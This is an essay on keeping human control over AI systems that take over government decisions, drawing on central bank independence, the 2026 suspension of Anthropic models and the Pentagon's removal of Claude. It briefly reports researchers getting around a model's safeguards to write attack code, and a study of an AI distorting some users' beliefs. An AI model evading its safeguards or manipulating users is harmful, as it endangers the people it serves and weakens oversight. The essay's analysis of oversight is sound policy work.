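Europeans can live with such a strict rule partly because the bank's main task is narrow and easy to check. In the speech *Central bank independence revisited*, ECB board member Mersch (2017) calls independence an exception in a democracy and says citizens can monitor a bank more easily if its mandate is clear and narrow. Statistical offices outside the bank calculate the inflation figures, so the bank can't hide a failure.

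Mersch explains that Article 130 doesn't protect the ECB's newer task of supervising large commercial banks, because that task rests on an EU regulation. Governments could amend the regulation without reopening the treaty, although they would probably still all have to agree. Deciding benefit claims is more like supervising banks than hitting an inflation target, because no single published number shows whether the decisions are right.

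A power to overrule a delegate also has to be cheap enough to use. *Executive Override of Central Banks* discusses a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, in which a government can overrule its central bank at a political cost. If the bank's policy would do damage L, and overruling it would cost c, the government steps in only when

L > c.

If c, the penalty ministers face for overriding a delegated decision, is close to zero, they will interfere whenever it suits them and delegation achieves nothing, while if c is very large they won't interfere even in a disaster. In Lohmann's model, the central bank also gives way in a severe shock because it expects the government to override it otherwise, so the power to override can work without being used. An ordinary claims system doesn't adjust its decisions to avoid being overridden, so someone would have to use the power.

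A government can keep the legal power to overrule an institution but consider it too politically damaging to use, as happened in Britain. Since 1946 the Treasury has had a general power to direct the Bank of England in the public interest, though it no longer covers monetary policy. During the 2008 financial crisis Alistair Darling, then Chancellor, asked whether he could use this power to change the Bank's emergency lending. His officials told him that it might be legal, but he feared a disastrous public row with the governor and did not use it. Parliament created a narrower power for financial crises in 2012.

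If the Treasury gave the Bank an order, the Bank's own staff would carry it out. A minister could likewise tell an AI system to apply a new rule. That is enough if the system works and only the policy is wrong, but if the system itself is faulty, the minister needs someone or something else to do the work.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models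 for everyone.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating attacks. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. On 26 June the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to report malicious activity. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

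The episode shows that a government can withdraw a leading AI system worldwide in an evening if one company runs it on its own servers and obeys. The method would have failed with a model that anyone can download, because people would have kept running their copies.

It also shows that such a decision may involve little procedure. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The Commerce Department probably relied on a type of letter that takes effect without public consultation, and Rozenshtein criticizes the letter for setting no standards. Officials can use a power with no stated test to stop a dangerous system quickly, but they could also use it to punish a company they dislike.

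The withdrawal is poor evidence about systems that public services depend on. It affected Anthropic's newest models, and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026), so anyone who had built a service on Fable could switch to another capable AI. The government was also restricting a private company's product, not taking back decisions it had delegated.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

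The US military's removal of Claude is a better test. In February 2026 President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. PBS reports that the company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and NASA, soon told FedScoop they had stopped using Anthropic's tools or planned to.

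The Pentagon found it harder to replace Claude. In March, Air Force Times (2026) described staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Staff and contractors were also reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives. Some expected the dispute to end and prepared to switch back. Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, used workflows built with Claude, so the data company Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. A contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* adds that people who have used a model for months learn the particular ways it fails, and that this knowledge is of little use with a new model.

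On 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the order, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Two weeks later an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

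So a determined organisation with a huge budget can apparently leave a supplier that its staff prefer. But the Pentagon was mostly moving the work to other AI models, and it is still largely unknown how well it could manage without AI. In March an official said that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. That is possible for some tasks but would be hopeless for others.

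### Making it possible to go back

An agency can most easily avoid depending on an AI system before it buys one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many American state leaders consider how to use AI without first asking whether they should. After the purchase, control depends on safeguards that can each fail in a different way.

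A sunset clause ends a delegation on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so opponents no longer need a majority to stop it. Under the Bank of England Act, a Treasury order overriding the Bank's independence expires, and the Bank regains its independence if nobody acts. A law delegating decisions to AI should do the opposite, returning the work to people by default. But the Reichstag renewed Hitler's Enabling Act when it was no longer free to refuse. A free legislature might also have little choice if expiry would leave thousands of claims undecided. It could reduce this risk by allowing renewal only if staff had recently shown that they could do the work themselves.

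Reserve powers fail if the only option is to shut everything down. A minister who can suspend one type of claim, or order a human review of every refusal, is more likely to act than one who has to stop all payments. The law should also specify who may use the power when the minister caused the problem.

Retained staff are the most expensive safeguard and the easiest to lose through inaction. Suppose an agency has 1,000 experts, 15% of them leave each year, and it hires nobody. After five years it has

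1,000 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 444.

Hiring 150 people a year would have kept the number of experts at 1,000. If the agency waits until the end of the fifth year and then adds 200 trained people a year, while 15% still leave annually, it will need more than six years to get back to 1,000. Headcount also overstates the remaining expertise if the experts who stay only review the system's output.

Exit terms in a contract can require the supplier to hand over records in a usable format and keep the service running during a changeover, and can fix the fee for leaving. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban charges for switching cloud providers. Such terms make it easier to change suppliers, but they don't give the agency staff who can decide cases without AI.

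Practice drills without the system test whether the other safeguards would work. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, years after dropping them, partly because an enemy could attack satellite navigation. An agency could give its staff a random batch of claims, hide the system's answers, and record their speed and accuracy. If the system processed the same claims in the background, claimants wouldn't have to wait longer for payment.

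Even a short delay before staff get started can leave a backlog that takes months to clear. Suppose 5,000 claims arrive each week, and staff need three weeks to get organised before they can decide 6,000 a week. They begin with a backlog of 15,000 and reduce it by 1,000 a week, so clearing it takes another 15 weeks. If they could decide only 4,500 a week, they would never catch up.

Managers can make a drill look better by choosing easy claims or bringing back retired staff for the day, so an outside auditor should choose the date and the claims. A small drill can also succeed when a full shutdown would fail, because 20 good caseworkers may be able to handle 1% of the claims but not all of them.

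### Rules that a person must decide

Another approach is to forbid AI from making certain decisions alone. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that in October 2026 Talia Khabrieva, who heads a law institute attached to the Russian government, proposed three such rules. Officials would keep decisions that require discretion, an agency would be presumed responsible for its automated decisions, and citizens could demand that a person consider their case.

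Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the more reason people have to get around it, and the easiest way is to have a person sign whatever the system recommends.

European law has begun to deal with this. The EU's data protection law still gives people a general right, which Britain replaced in 2025, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under this ruling, what matters is which person or system has effective authority, even if someone else signs the decision. But anyone relying on the ruling must still find out how much the signatory depended on the score.

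The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for systems of this kind.

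A stop button gives people control in the narrower sense that they can halt a system when it misbehaves. But the Act's oversight rules don't require an agency to keep staff who could take over the work after someone presses it. They do require people to guard against automation bias, although experiments suggest that people often can't.

### Promises of human control

Several leaders promised to protect human control in late 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, but disclosure and independent checks would give outsiders something to measure.

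Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary claimed both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that position. In 2024, by contrast, the White House published an agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was much narrower, so it was harder for either side to reinterpret.

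OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only when they can show adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Even a good measure of ability would not show how much authority people had delegated. For example, the hypothetical benefits agency lost control to a system that did little more than read claims.

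### What researchers have measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content AI creates and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes, and how complex legislation is. They would also track AI's involvement in lobbying, since that could turn economic power into political power.

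Some of these signs would be hard to interpret. Legislation was complex long before AI, and AI could help drafters simplify it. A company might describe a decision as human because a director approved it. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and when the loss of influence becomes critical.

Researchers have since measured parts of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% during the first eight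 months of 2025, but was lower in November. METR's assessment of Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

None of them measures effective authority in a government. Surveys of officials mostly cover access to AI and its use. In a 2024 survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 59% of American state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available. That figure doesn't show how much authority agencies have delegated, because an agency could give every employee a chatbot without delegating any decisions, or delegate every decision to a single system.

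### Signs an agency could measure

An agency could collect better evidence from its own records. Each measurement must allow for a reassuring result as well as a worrying one, or it could only confirm people's fears.

| Sign | Source of data | Worrying result | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Decision logs, with known errors planted among the cases | Few overrides, and reviewers miss most planted errors | Few overrides, and reviewers catch most planted errors |
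| Time to resume manual work | Unannounced drills | The time grows each year | The time stays within a limit set in advance |
| Decisions without a named person | A register linking each decision to an official | The share rises for decisions that need judgement | Nearly all such decisions apply a fixed formula |
| Repeal of review duties | Statutes, internal rules and contracts | The agency drops checks to save time | The agency replaces a check with one that finds more errors |
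| AI drafting rules about AI | Drafting records and a duty to disclose | The same system drafts and reviews the rules | Officials regularly rewrite drafts, and lawyers check them without AI |

The override rate means little by itself. If a share e of the system's recommendations is wrong, reviewers catch a share c of those, and they mistakenly overrule a share f of the correct ones, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

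Suppose reviewers never overrule a correct recommendation. An agency whose system is wrong 2% of the time and whose reviewers catch 90% of the errors has an override rate of 1.8%. So does an agency whose system is wrong 20% of the time and whose reviewers catch 9% of the errors. But the first agency lets through wrong decisions in only 0.2% of all cases, and the second in about 18%. Planting errors can distinguish the two because it directly measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

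A register of named officials can also be misleading if one official's name is on thousands of decisions a day, so it should record how many decisions each person made.

Changes to review duties are easier to see when a legislature makes them, as Britain's Parliament did in 2025 when it loosened the country's limits on automated decisions. A manager who removes a second check from office software may leave no public record, so auditors would have to compare the software's settings from one year to the next to find the change.

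AI drafting is the hardest sign to detect. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The subject was harmless, but his colleagues had no way of knowing who or what had drafted the text. A parliament could require sponsors to disclose AI drafting, and apply a stricter rule to any bill that gives AI more authority or weakens a check on it.

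Publishing these figures would also tempt managers to improve them artificially. If an agency sets a 5% override target, reviewers can reach it by rejecting good recommendations at random. An audit office that answers to the legislature would be a better judge than the agency, provided its auditors don't rely on the same AI system.

Staff numbers are a useful first thing to check because they can give early warning and every agency already has them in its payroll records. If the agency with 1,000 experts needs 600 of them to run without the system, and 15% leave each year and are not replaced, it will fall below 600 during the fourth year, which is within a single term of many parliaments.
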